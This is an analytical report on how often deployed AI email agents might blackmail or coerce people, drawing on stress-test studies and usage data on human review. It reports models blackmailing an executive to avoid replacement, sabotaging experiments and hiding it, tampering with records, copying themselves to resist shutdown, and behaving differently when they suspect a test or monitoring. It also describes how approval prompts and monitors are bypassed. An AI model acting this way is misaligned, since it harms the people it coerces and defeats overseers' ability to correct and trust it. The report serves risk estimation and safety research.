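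Even an agent's name can affect its behavior. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. They suspect that under a different name, the model follows the character instilled by its safety training less closely. The agent in the blackmail test was called Alex, so this evidence suggests that a company that gives its email agent a new name is slightly closer to the test conditions than one that doesn't.

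### When the model thinks it is being tested

To see how evaluation awareness affects the results, Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first work out which. The model called the situation real in 21.4% of 500 runs, called it an evaluation in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

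Taken at face value, this suggests that the test understates the danger, a possibility Anthropic raises. Anthropic also warns that what a model writes may not match the process that produced its action. In addition, the researchers did not assign the two beliefs, so the runs were grouped by what the model wrote. Concluding that the situation is real may make blackmail more likely, or the model may be more likely to write that the situation is real when it is already heading toward blackmail.

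The notice also lowered the overall blackmail rate. The percentages correspond to about 59 cases of blackmail among the runs that the model called real and 21 among those it called evaluations. Even if it had blackmailed in every run it left unclassified, its overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% and 96% in the versions with no notice. Most of that drop came from the runs that the model called evaluations. It still blackmailed in more than half of the runs that it called real. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a setting is real when nothing prompts them to question it.

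*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, since its scenario stated outright that the models were in a behavioral evaluation. Harmful behavior fell in Claude Sonnet 4 to the level it showed under a high stated chance of an audit, fell partway in DeepSeek-R1, and hardly changed in Claude Opus 4. The Claude Opus 4 result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 55.1% and 6.5% rates, in which believing it was in a test caused the lower rate. If that were so, telling the model it was in a test should have lowered the rate substantially. However, the model may not have believed what it was told, and the transcript alone is not enough to check.

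Neither percentage can be used as an estimate of behavior in deployment. Agents in real offices aren't told to consider whether their inbox is part of a test. An agent might also mistake real work for a test, for instance after reading an unusually dramatic email, and hold back for that reason.

### What newer models score

The models in the 2025 experiment are now old, and their rates are best treated as historical. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Anthropic attributes the earlier failures mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples it used to train Claude 4 were chats in which the model had no tools, and good behavior in chats did not carry over to an agent with email access.

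How reassuring a zero rate of misbehavior on a stress test is depends on how the developer achieved it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of test-like scenarios in which the AI declined to misbehave. This lowered its average rate of misbehavior across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasons for declining to the training responses lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement. This result is more encouraging because the conversations barely resemble the tests, so the improvement is less likely to be limited to them.

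Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had any training on the look-alike scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it can hide misalignment without removing much of it. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this view. It scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on. Its blackmail score is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a real office with a different secret and a different threat.

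A newer difficulty is that the test is now well known, so models may have seen it in training. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenario, so their initial training data could not have included it. A later model trained on dozens of articles about Kyle Johnson's affair may recognize the story from its first few emails.

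There is direct evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low partly because it recognized the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Claude Opus 4's rate was 96%, so recognizing the test seems to explain only a minor share of the improvement, at least if the suppression worked well.

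Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test will not fully solve this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's assessment that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't mention the difference. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on a later model's system card (the safety report released with it), notes that the later model voiced such suspicions more than its recent predecessors, although another of Anthropic's measurements suggested the opposite.

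The perfect scores also come from one developer's models. The Claude results show that training can greatly reduce blackmail in this scenario, but if the firm's agent runs on another developer's model, they don't show that the model was trained to the same standard.

### Tests that vary the surroundings

According to Elstner's summary for the AI Alignment Forum, Hopman and colleagues (2026) built four realistic settings for *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* in which an agent could scheme to preserve itself, acquire resources or protect its goals. Without added encouragement, scheming rates were near zero except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reached 3% in one setting.

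They then added short passages to the agents' instructions. Passages written to encourage initiative and a strong attachment to goals could produce high rates of scheming, but passages copied from the instructions of agents in commercial use rarely did. This finding is the most relevant here to an ordinary office, since a firm's mail agent presumably runs on instructions like the commercial ones. In one case, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 7%. Two firms' agents could therefore differ considerably in their propensity to scheme, even with the same model and the same secrets in the mail, because one agent has permission to use one more tool.

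*SchemeArena* covers far more situations, with 400 scenarios built from 1,334 real software tools. Ruan and colleagues tested five models, switching individual features of the scenarios on and off. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, raised the rate of scheming by about 2 to 8 percentage points, far less than the long-term goals described in the previous section did.

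This seems surprising given Anthropic's results, where a replacement threat alone raised Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from zero to 86%. The likely explanation is that an agent in *SchemeArena* could usually avoid replacement by doing its job well, whereas Alex could avoid it only by stopping Kyle. If so, an estimator should distinguish between threats an agent can avoid by doing its job and threats it can't. A note saying the firm will replace the agent unless the agent clears the backlog is probably far less dangerous than one saying the firm will replace it on Friday regardless.

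The effect of goals in *SchemeArena* needs a similar qualification. In one scenario, an AI security auditor at a bank has the long-term goal to "establish persistent access and create dependencies that ensure your continued deployment", which is nearly an order to misbehave. The benchmark provides no evidence that ordinary goals, such as collecting invoices on time or keeping customers happy, would triple the rate of scheming.

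The low end of the benchmark's range is also doubtful. Ruan and colleagues used a model to judge the transcripts and checked its verdicts against human labels on 250 runs. The judge model caught every case of scheming, 83.03% of its verdicts were correct, and 83.03% of the runs it flagged were real cases. These figures are consistent only if it flagged every run, including the roughly 17% that people labeled as not scheming. The check therefore gives no evidence that the judge model can recognize a run without scheming. Some of the 22% to 32% of runs counted as scheming with every feature switched off may be false alarms.

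#### Monitoring and audits

Studies disagree on whether agents behave better when they know that someone might check. In *SchemeArena*, telling agents that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning raised scheming by about five points in o1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led these models to plan more carefully around it. Elstner likewise reports that more oversight sometimes raised scheming, by up to 25%.

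*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* found the opposite in the blackmail scenario, where harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the audit probability stated in the instructions rose from zero to 95%. The models also mentioned the probability more in their reasoning as it increased. Telling them that blackmail would lead to layoffs in the engineering team, or to the deactivation of other agents, made no consistent difference. The models generally acknowledged these consequences and went ahead with the blackmail.

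Both findings could be right, because an agent warned about audits can't know whether it will be caught, while a notice about monitoring may tell it which channel to avoid. The studies also tested different models and different kinds of misbehavior. For the firm, it matters more that neither measure counts as human review in the exposure chain, because an auditor who reads a threat after the agent has sent it is too late to stop it. Announcing audits can at most change the agent's propensity for coercion, but requiring approval of each email removes the episode from the exposed group.

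### Scenarios chosen because models failed in them

Most of the evidence on the newest models comes from searches for failures. Lynch and colleagues wrote simulated deployments and ran them with Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the people and systems around the agent. They read the transcripts by hand and selected those with convincing evidence of harm. They then ran each selected scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 judge the outcomes.

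In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them, while ten of the twelve models tested never interfered secretly. In another scenario, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

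These are cases of sabotage and fraud, and the report's link to coercion is looser. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote, so the demand came from the user. Another simulation drew on a real incident in which an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer. When the operator in the simulation told Gemini to shut down, it copied its memory files to a public website and later to a hidden one. Gemini resisted a threat to its existence without threatening anyone, perhaps because it had no leverage over the operator.

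Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for interesting failures and that their scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were working on. A low rate for another model may therefore only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would elicit the behavior. Twenty runs can show that a behavior recurs in a model, but they are too few to rank models. The method they use for error bars gives a range for the true rate of 0% to about 16% for zero cases in 20 runs, and 5% to 36% for three cases.

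The scenario's script also affects the results. The main example of an agent coaching an employee to leak a safety result comes from Claude Opus 4.5, but that model never leaked anything directly in its 20 runs of the final scenario. It leaked more often in earlier drafts, in which the human colleague took a more active part.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) used automated audits to test Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, and many of those cases came from overeagerness, including too much role-playing. That rate is far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19 runs out of 20, even though both groups of researchers tried to tempt the model. Rates for one family of models can differ this much when one group reports a selected scenario and the other reports an average over many.

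### How much weight contrived scenarios can bear

Contrived tests are good evidence that a behavior is possible, since a single clear transcript is enough to show it, however long the researchers searched for it. The tests showed that most leading models can write a blackmail letter on their own initiative even though they refuse to write one for a user, which a developer might not have expected before 2025.

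The stress tests also exposed a weakness that developers shared. Anthropic tuned its prompts against two Claude models, and the same prompts worked on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, against which nobody had tuned them. The high rates in the two Claude models could simply reflect the tuning, but prompts that exploited a quirk of Claude would probably not have worked so well on the other models. The discovery also led Anthropic to the gap in its safety training.

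The objection is that a search of this kind provides almost no information about frequency, because if researchers keep revising a scenario until a model fails, the final rate depends partly on how long they kept going. Similarly, engineers who load a beam until it breaks learn how much it can hold, but not how often bridges collapse. Anthropic takes a similar position. It considers its exact scenarios unlikely in the real world and does not expect such situations to be common for the models of the time.

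The objection is correct for the firm's estimate, and searched-for scenarios should not be treated as a sample of what office agents encounter. But agents' real propensity for coercion is not necessarily lower than the measured rates in every case. The lack of alternatives and the conspicuous secret probably raise those rates, while agents' recognition of the test may lower them. Nobody has measured the net effect for agents in real offices.

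More realistic tests partly address this problem. *AutoHoney* (2026) presents an automated way to plant opportunities for scheming in real production code, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But realism is hard to achieve. When people rated a sample of *SchemeArena*'s scenarios on a scale from 1 to 4, the agents' roles scored 3.88 for plausibility, but the tasks scored only 2.70 for whether an agent could complete them.

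### Which conditions move the rate most

Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing these effects, because a model with a rate of 96% can rise by at most 4 points. The odds introduced in the previous section make the effects more comparable. The table converts some of the published rates to odds.

| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict added to a threat | DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 79% | up 2-fold |
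| Goal conflict added to a threat | Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 96% | up 4-fold |
| Goal conflict added to a threat | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 65% | up about 180-fold |
| Permissive instructions added | Ministral 8B | 18% | 68% | up 10-fold |
| Direct prohibition added | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 37% | down 41-fold |
| Actions monitored (scheming) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63% | 69% | up 1.3-fold |

Whether the agent has a motive matters most, because blackmail disappeared in the 2025 test when the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict. The agent's instructions come next, and so do its tools, judging by the drop from 59% to 7% that Elstner reports. Monitoring has a smaller and less predictable effect. The choice of model matters about as much as any of these factors, since Claude Opus 4 and the Claude models that followed it are at opposite ends of the scale in the same scenario.

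An estimator cannot correct a test rate with a standard set of multipliers, as the first three rows show. The same goal conflict doubled the odds for one model and raised them about 180-fold for another, though the second figure is rough because it rests on a single case of blackmail in 100 runs. A multiplier from one model may be badly wrong for another, and the combined effect of several changes may not equal the product of their separate effects.

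In the invented example of 250 exposed episodes a year, the firm would expect 240 blackmail attempts at Claude Opus 4's rate when it faced both a threat and a goal conflict. It would expect about 17 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate with evaluation awareness suppressed, and none at that model's rate without that suppression. All three figures come from tests of one developer's models in one fictional company. To choose one of these figures or a value between them, the firm would have to combine results across the situations its own agent meets, using its own model, instructions and permissions.

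## What usage data show about agents acting without human review

Large-scale usage data exist for only the last of the three terms in the exposure chain, the share of episodes without human review. The best direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on two sources.

One source is Anthropic's public API, through which other firms' software sends requests to Claude. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers and had Claude label each one using the surrounding instructions and conversation. The sample covers many kinds of agent, including some that handle mail, but it contains single calls rather than whole episodes. The other source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Nearly all of those sessions involve programming,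 so they show supervision in detail, but in a setting unlike the firm's mailroom.

### What "a human in the loop" covers

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Involvement is a much looser category than review, so the 73% figure is not the share of actions that a person checked. For example, a manager who tells an agent to clear her inbox and then leaves her desk is involved, but she sees none of the replies before the agent sends them.

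The labels also tend to overstate human involvement. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. One cause was text from a person who was not directing the agent, such as a user's message that the agent was only moderating. Claude may make this error especially often with mail agents, since most of what they read is written by people.

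The true share of calls with a human involved is therefore probably below 73%, and the share without one above 27%. The share of actions that no human reviews could still be lower than 27%, because a customer's software may, for example, hold an outgoing email for approval after the tool call, where Anthropic cannot see it. The 27% may also include calls that Claude could not classify, because the labelling scheme had an opt-out category.

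Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, may bring the harder tasks. The firm should not assume that humans are involved in 87% of its agent's calls because sorting mail is simple, since people automate simple, repetitive jobs so that they don't have to attend to them.

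Sampling by tool call adds another distortion, because a long coding task contributes far more calls than a short office task. If a human is involved in 80% of the calls in a 95-call coding task and 20% of the calls in a 5-call mail task, the share across all calls is 77%, but the average of the two tasks is 50%. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sampled calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent, so the published average could be far above or below the figure for mail agents.

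### Unreviewed actions that nobody can undo

Irreversible calls are the most relevant because a threat cannot be taken back once it is sent. Claude marked only 0.8% of calls as irreversible, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example. Multiplying 0.8% by the 27% of calls without apparent human involvement gives an estimate of 0.22% for calls with both properties. This estimate assumes that irreversible calls lack human involvement as often as other calls do.

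Without that assumption, two separate shares, a and b, fix only a range for their overlap:

**max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(a, b)**

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller share, and it can be zero unless the two shares add up to more than 100%. Here the range runs from 0 to 0.8%:

| Irreversible calls without apparent human involvement | Share of all calls with both properties | Approximate number in the sample |
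|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.08% | 800 |
| 27% (independence) | 0.22% | 2,200 |
| All | 0.8% | 8,000 |

The exposure chain uses the chance that nobody checks an action given that the agent is about to take it, which is closer to the left column than the middle one. Every entry in the middle column is below 1%, but that doesn't show this chance is small, because the published shares put no limit on it.

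The share of irreversible calls made without human review may be lower or higher than 27%. Companies have most reason to require approval where mistakes are permanent, which would lower the share. But some unattended agents exist only to send messages, which are hard to take back, and this would raise it. One group of calls in the sample came from agents automatically sending meeting reminders, and it had one of the highest autonomy ratings. Claude labelled individual calls for both reversibility and human involvement, so Anthropic could probably settle the question by publishing the share of irreversible calls that had no human review.

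The 0.8% figure is also sensitive to small labeling errors. If Claude wrongly marked one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points.

The same formula is more informative for larger shares. Human involvement was apparent in 73% of calls and 80% had safeguards, so at least 53% had both. At least 7% had a safeguard but no apparent human involvement, and up to 20% may have had neither. An agent in that last group might be able to write to anyone in the company without a person or a permission setting to stop it.

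### Agents that monitor business email

The agents in the sample most like those in the blackmail tests monitor email and alert operators to urgent business messages. Claude rated each call in the sample from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the researchers averaged the ratings within groups of similar calls. The email-monitoring group averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk.

The autonomy score is evidence that companies already let agents read business mail largely on their own. But it measures how independently an agent seems to operate, not whether someone approves what it sends. Anthropic also cannot distinguish real work from tests, so some of these calls could come from researchers testing agents in a simulated office.

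The low risk score is reasonable for the task itself. A score of 1 means that nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and a false alarm about an urgent message takes up a minute of an operator's time. But the score would probably not reflect latent leverage, meaning damaging information that the agent has read but not yet used. Each call is scored separately, and opening an email about an affair does no harm until a later call uses the information.

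Sensitive material can raise the score when handling it is the task. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records, for example, averaged 4.4. But in a mail cluster, the secret would be one message among thousands of delivery notices and meeting requests. If one call in 1,000 involved something damaging enough to score 9 instead of 1.7, the cluster's average would rise by less than 0.01. A low average therefore gives almost no information about how often such agents hold leverage.

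### Coding sessions without approval

In Claude Code, the researchers could measure permission settings directly. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Growing trust could explain the difference, but so could the product's original default, which required approval for every action and which some newcomers may not have changed yet. People who dislike working with agents may also stop long before their 750th session, which would raise the share among those who remain.

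Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses this interpretation and says that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing.

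That argument is good for code but weaker for coercion. A programmer who notices a bad edit can usually reverse it, but an agent can send a threatening email in a single call, so a person watching would have to step in between the agent's decision and the call. The interruptions in the data mostly had other purposes. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

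Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation. These stops are useful when an agent is unsure what the user wants, but they protect people less well against an agent that has chosen a harmful act, as when the agent called Alex wrote to Kyle Johnson without asking anyone first.

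Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. At some point, 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. About 43% of users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. The 25% covers users of all experience levels, so comparing it with the earlier 20% and 40% does not show whether use of the mode rose or fell.

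In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Most actions therefore have no human review, whatever the user's experience or trust in the agent. An estimator would need to add a term to the chain for the chance that the classifier lets a coercive act through. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, but its miss rate for threats could be quite different, because a threatening email to a colleague contains no dangerous command.

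### Whether people read what they approve

Permission settings show how often an agent asks for approval, but not whether anyone reads the request. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that many approve without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence, since most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they object when a request interests them.

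An experiment provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue.

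The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a finance director whose agent is writing to his board. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier. Still, a second experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found a similar but milder problem. Participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 40% of the overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts. Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 67%, but they saw prompts only for actions their rules referred to them, so the two groups were not judging the same requests.

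These results allow an estimate of how much inattention could change the review term. Suppose the agent asks for approval in 75% of sessions, as the Claude Code figure loosely implies, and a person who sees a harmful request stops it 13.6% of the time. About 90% of harmful actions would then go ahead. If people stopped 60% of the harmful requests they saw, as in the second experiment, about 55% would go ahead. In the invented example from earlier, 1,000 episodes had both leverage and a threat or conflict, and a quarter of them went without review. Replacing that quarter with 55% to 90% raises the number of exposed episodes from 250 to between 550 and 900.

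That is a substantial increase, but an estimate of a quarter can be too low by at most a factor of four, since no share can exceed 100%. It could be too high by a much larger factor if firms guard their sensitive mailboxes closely. A threat in plain English is also easier to recognize than a dangerous line of code, so reviewers of email might be more reliable than the testers.

#### An independent survey

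Independent evidence on approval habits comes mostly from programmers. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for access to the internet, external services or connected tools, at 36%. For a mail agent, reading sensitive files resembles finding leverage and external access resembles using it, so the step that sends the threat gets less scrutiny.

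Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

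They also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it elsewhere, but found none. Greater autonomy tended to go with more approval without close review and had no significant association with the use of safeguards such as restricted access. This suggests that gaps in supervision tend to occur together in the same people's work, which matters for the joint share. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so many of the others might not find out about a harmful action afterwards either.

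The sample is not representative. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid panel, and they discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. The answers are also self-reported. But the survey is independent of the companies that sell agents, and its results agree with Anthropic's experiment on the main point, that asking for approval often fails to produce a careful check.

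Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they reported giving agents, compared with 2% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. A firm would therefore learn more from how its own staff use the agent than from an average for email work.

### Longer runs and office work

Most turns in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled. The number of actions is a more useful guide to supervision than time, since a faster model takes more actions per minute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to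 about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

The researchers also had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Blackmail in the stress tests was a decision about how to do it, since the company set the goal and the model chose how to pursue it. A person who sets an agent's goal may still have no say over the messages the agent writes to achieve it.

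All of these sessions were interactive, with a person typing prompts. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it acknowledges is a substantial share of activity. The data therefore omit cases such as an agent that runs overnight on a schedule, and probably understate how often agents act with nobody present.

OpenAI's data on its own coding agent, Codex, show a similar move toward larger assignments. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a classifier, whose prompts they published, to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The heaviest 1% of users inside OpenAI ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and nobody could read every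 action at that rate. Outside the company, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once during the week studied. The paper does not measure approvals, so it shows only that close review is becoming harder.

Agents are also spreading into work that looks more like the firm's. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled over the study's seven months, from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions. Codex use grew faster among non-developers than among developers. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* describes 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with an agent built for general office work. The largest category was business processes and operations, at about 33% according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*, while software development made up 9%. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports that the sessions came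 from more than 600,000 organizations.

People seem to stay more involved in this kind of work than in coding. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, which groups ordinary chat with Cowork, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. About two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy came from people delegating more of the same task in Claude Code, rather than using it for different tasks. About 7% of work conversations in chat and Cowork produced an email draft. If the user reads and sends that draft herself, the episode is not exposed.

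Product changes could narrow this difference quickly. Cowork's scheduled tasks no longer need the user's device to be online, as TechRadar notes, so an agent can compile a report while its user sleeps. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. An office assistant that used to ask before sending each message may now send it after only an automated check, even though nobody has changed a setting.

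## How leverage, shutdown threats and goal conflicts could be counted

No one appears to have published a count of how often deployed agents hold leverage, read a replacement threat or face a goal conflict. Anthropic's usage study labeled nearly a million tool calls for risk, autonomy and human involvement, but not for any of these three conditions.

Developers can already count rare patterns that depend on what people write. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might undermine a user's judgment. It found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The conditions for coercion are probably much rarer, and labelers would need definitions they could apply to a transcript before they could count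 them.

### Existing, read and connected

An agent may never open the company file that contains a secret, or may open it without seeing that the secret is relevant. A labeler should therefore record three stages for each condition: whether the information was in the files or systems the agent could access, whether it entered the agent's context, and whether the agent recognized its relevance. In the table, "context" means the model's input when it chooses its next action.

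| Condition | It exists | The agent has read it | The agent connects it to its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | The director's mailbox holds a message about his affair | The message is in the agent's context | The agent's reasoning links the affair to the director's decision |
| Replacement threat | The firm has decided to switch assistants | The IT manager's note is in the context | The agent recognizes that it is the assistant in the note |
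| Goal conflict | The new head of sales wants to drop small accounts | Her email is in the context | The agent notes that its instructions say to keep every customer |

Exposure frequency should be counted at the middle stage. Stress tests place the secret and the notice in the model's context, so their rates already include runs in which the model failed to connect the two. Counting only episodes in which the agent connected them, and then multiplying by a stress-test rate, would reduce the estimate twice for the same failures.

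The other two stages are still worth recording. The leverage that exists limits what an agent could find by searching for it. If agents in offices make the connection less often than models in tests, that would show how much placing the important facts close together raises the rate in tests. The last stage is the hardest to label because it depends on reasoning that the agent may not write down.

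### Leverage

An item could count as leverage if its disclosure or use could seriously harm an identifiable person who can influence a decision about the agent or its task. Requiring that influence excludes most damaging material, but transcripts rarely show who has it, such as who approves software purchases. The labeler could therefore mark every damaging item, and the company could then match the names against a list of decision-makers.

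Permissions that let an agent cause harm should be labeled separately from access to secrets. Any agent that can delete a shared drive could hurt the people who use it, so if both were labeled as leverage, most office deployments would count as having it. The 2025 blackmail rates came from a scenario with a secret and shouldn't be applied to all those agents.

Permission records would show which agents can open mail, personnel files or legal files. Anthropic lets users set permissions for each kind of action, so one record could show that an agent can both read a director's mailbox and send mail without approval. Each installation needs its own record because the same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

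Researchers can learn little about a mailbox's contents from an agent's permission to open it, so they would also need to code a sample of real mail. Suppose they read 10,000 messages from mailboxes that agents can open and find five that could seriously harm a decision-maker. If such messages are evenly spread, an agent that reads 50 messages per episode would encounter at least one in about 2.5% of episodes. The figure could be very different if all five came from one director's mailbox, so coders should record where each message came from and how serious it is.

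### Replacement threats

The labeler would record a replacement threat when text in the agent's context states or implies that the people in charge will shut down, replace or restrict the agent. False notices would count, but news about other AI systems and messages that only end a task would not.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models obeyed six kinds of stop request inserted into recorded agent sessions. Because the requests were inserted, the results don't show how often such requests occur naturally. In replays of 50 real coding sessions, the models disobeyed 2.7% of plain requests to stop but only 0.3% of notices that a team had cancelled the task, so the wording matters. Neither request is a replacement threat under the rule above, because the company may give the same agent another job a minute later. A labeler should note what will happen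 to the agent, when it will happen, and whether the agent could prevent it by working well.

Biyani and colleagues also planted a shutdown order in files and query results that the agent read during coding tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did. Stopping was the wrong response because nobody with authority had sent the order. The labeler should mark the notice as read for both models, and the difference in how they responded should count toward the estimate of conditional propensity.

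Researchers could look for real shutdown notices by starting from shutdowns in company records and searching what each agent read in the preceding weeks. This would be much faster than searching random episodes, although it would miss false notices and plans that the company later dropped. In a survey by Sinch, a communications company, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a deployed agent (*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). Decisions that could produce a replacement threat therefore seem common, but managers may switch an agent off before any message about the decision reaches it.

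### Goal conflicts

A labeler should count a goal conflict only if they can quote both an instruction to the agent that is still in force and evidence that someone in charge now wants something incompatible with it.

A company could look for goal conflicts in changed instructions, blocked tasks and rejected work. For changed instructions, it could compare when it changed a policy with when it updated the agent's instructions. Any episode between those dates in which the agent reads the new policy and has a task the policy affects is a likely conflict. The company could find blocked tasks in logs of refused permissions, and rejected work in transcripts.

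Coding data suggest that an estimate based on these traces would greatly overcount conflicts. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) defines pushback as a message that corrects the agent, rejects its work, interrupts it or redirects it because of something it did. This includes a user pointing out a case that the agent's answer doesn't cover, even though what the user wants hasn't changed. In one dataset of real coding sessions, users pushed back in 41% of turns, and an estimator who treated pushback as a goal conflict would count every one of those turns.

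In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for breakdowns that became visible when a developer objected, and found 16,118. The most common kind, at 38%, was the agent breaking an explicit constraint. In most of these cases, the developer's goal presumably stayed the same and the agent failed to meet it. Changes of mind are closer to a goal conflict, and Anthropic found that about 5% of interruptions in Claude Code were to change requirements partway through a task. But the person who set the goal is usually replacing it, so the agent has one new goal instead of two incompatible ones.

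Conflicts seem more likely when one person writes the agent's standing instructions and another changes the plan. Counting pushback can miss these cases, because the person who changes the plan may never write to the agent. If the head of sales emails the change only to her team, for example, that email would be the only sign of the conflict.

### A study that could measure them together

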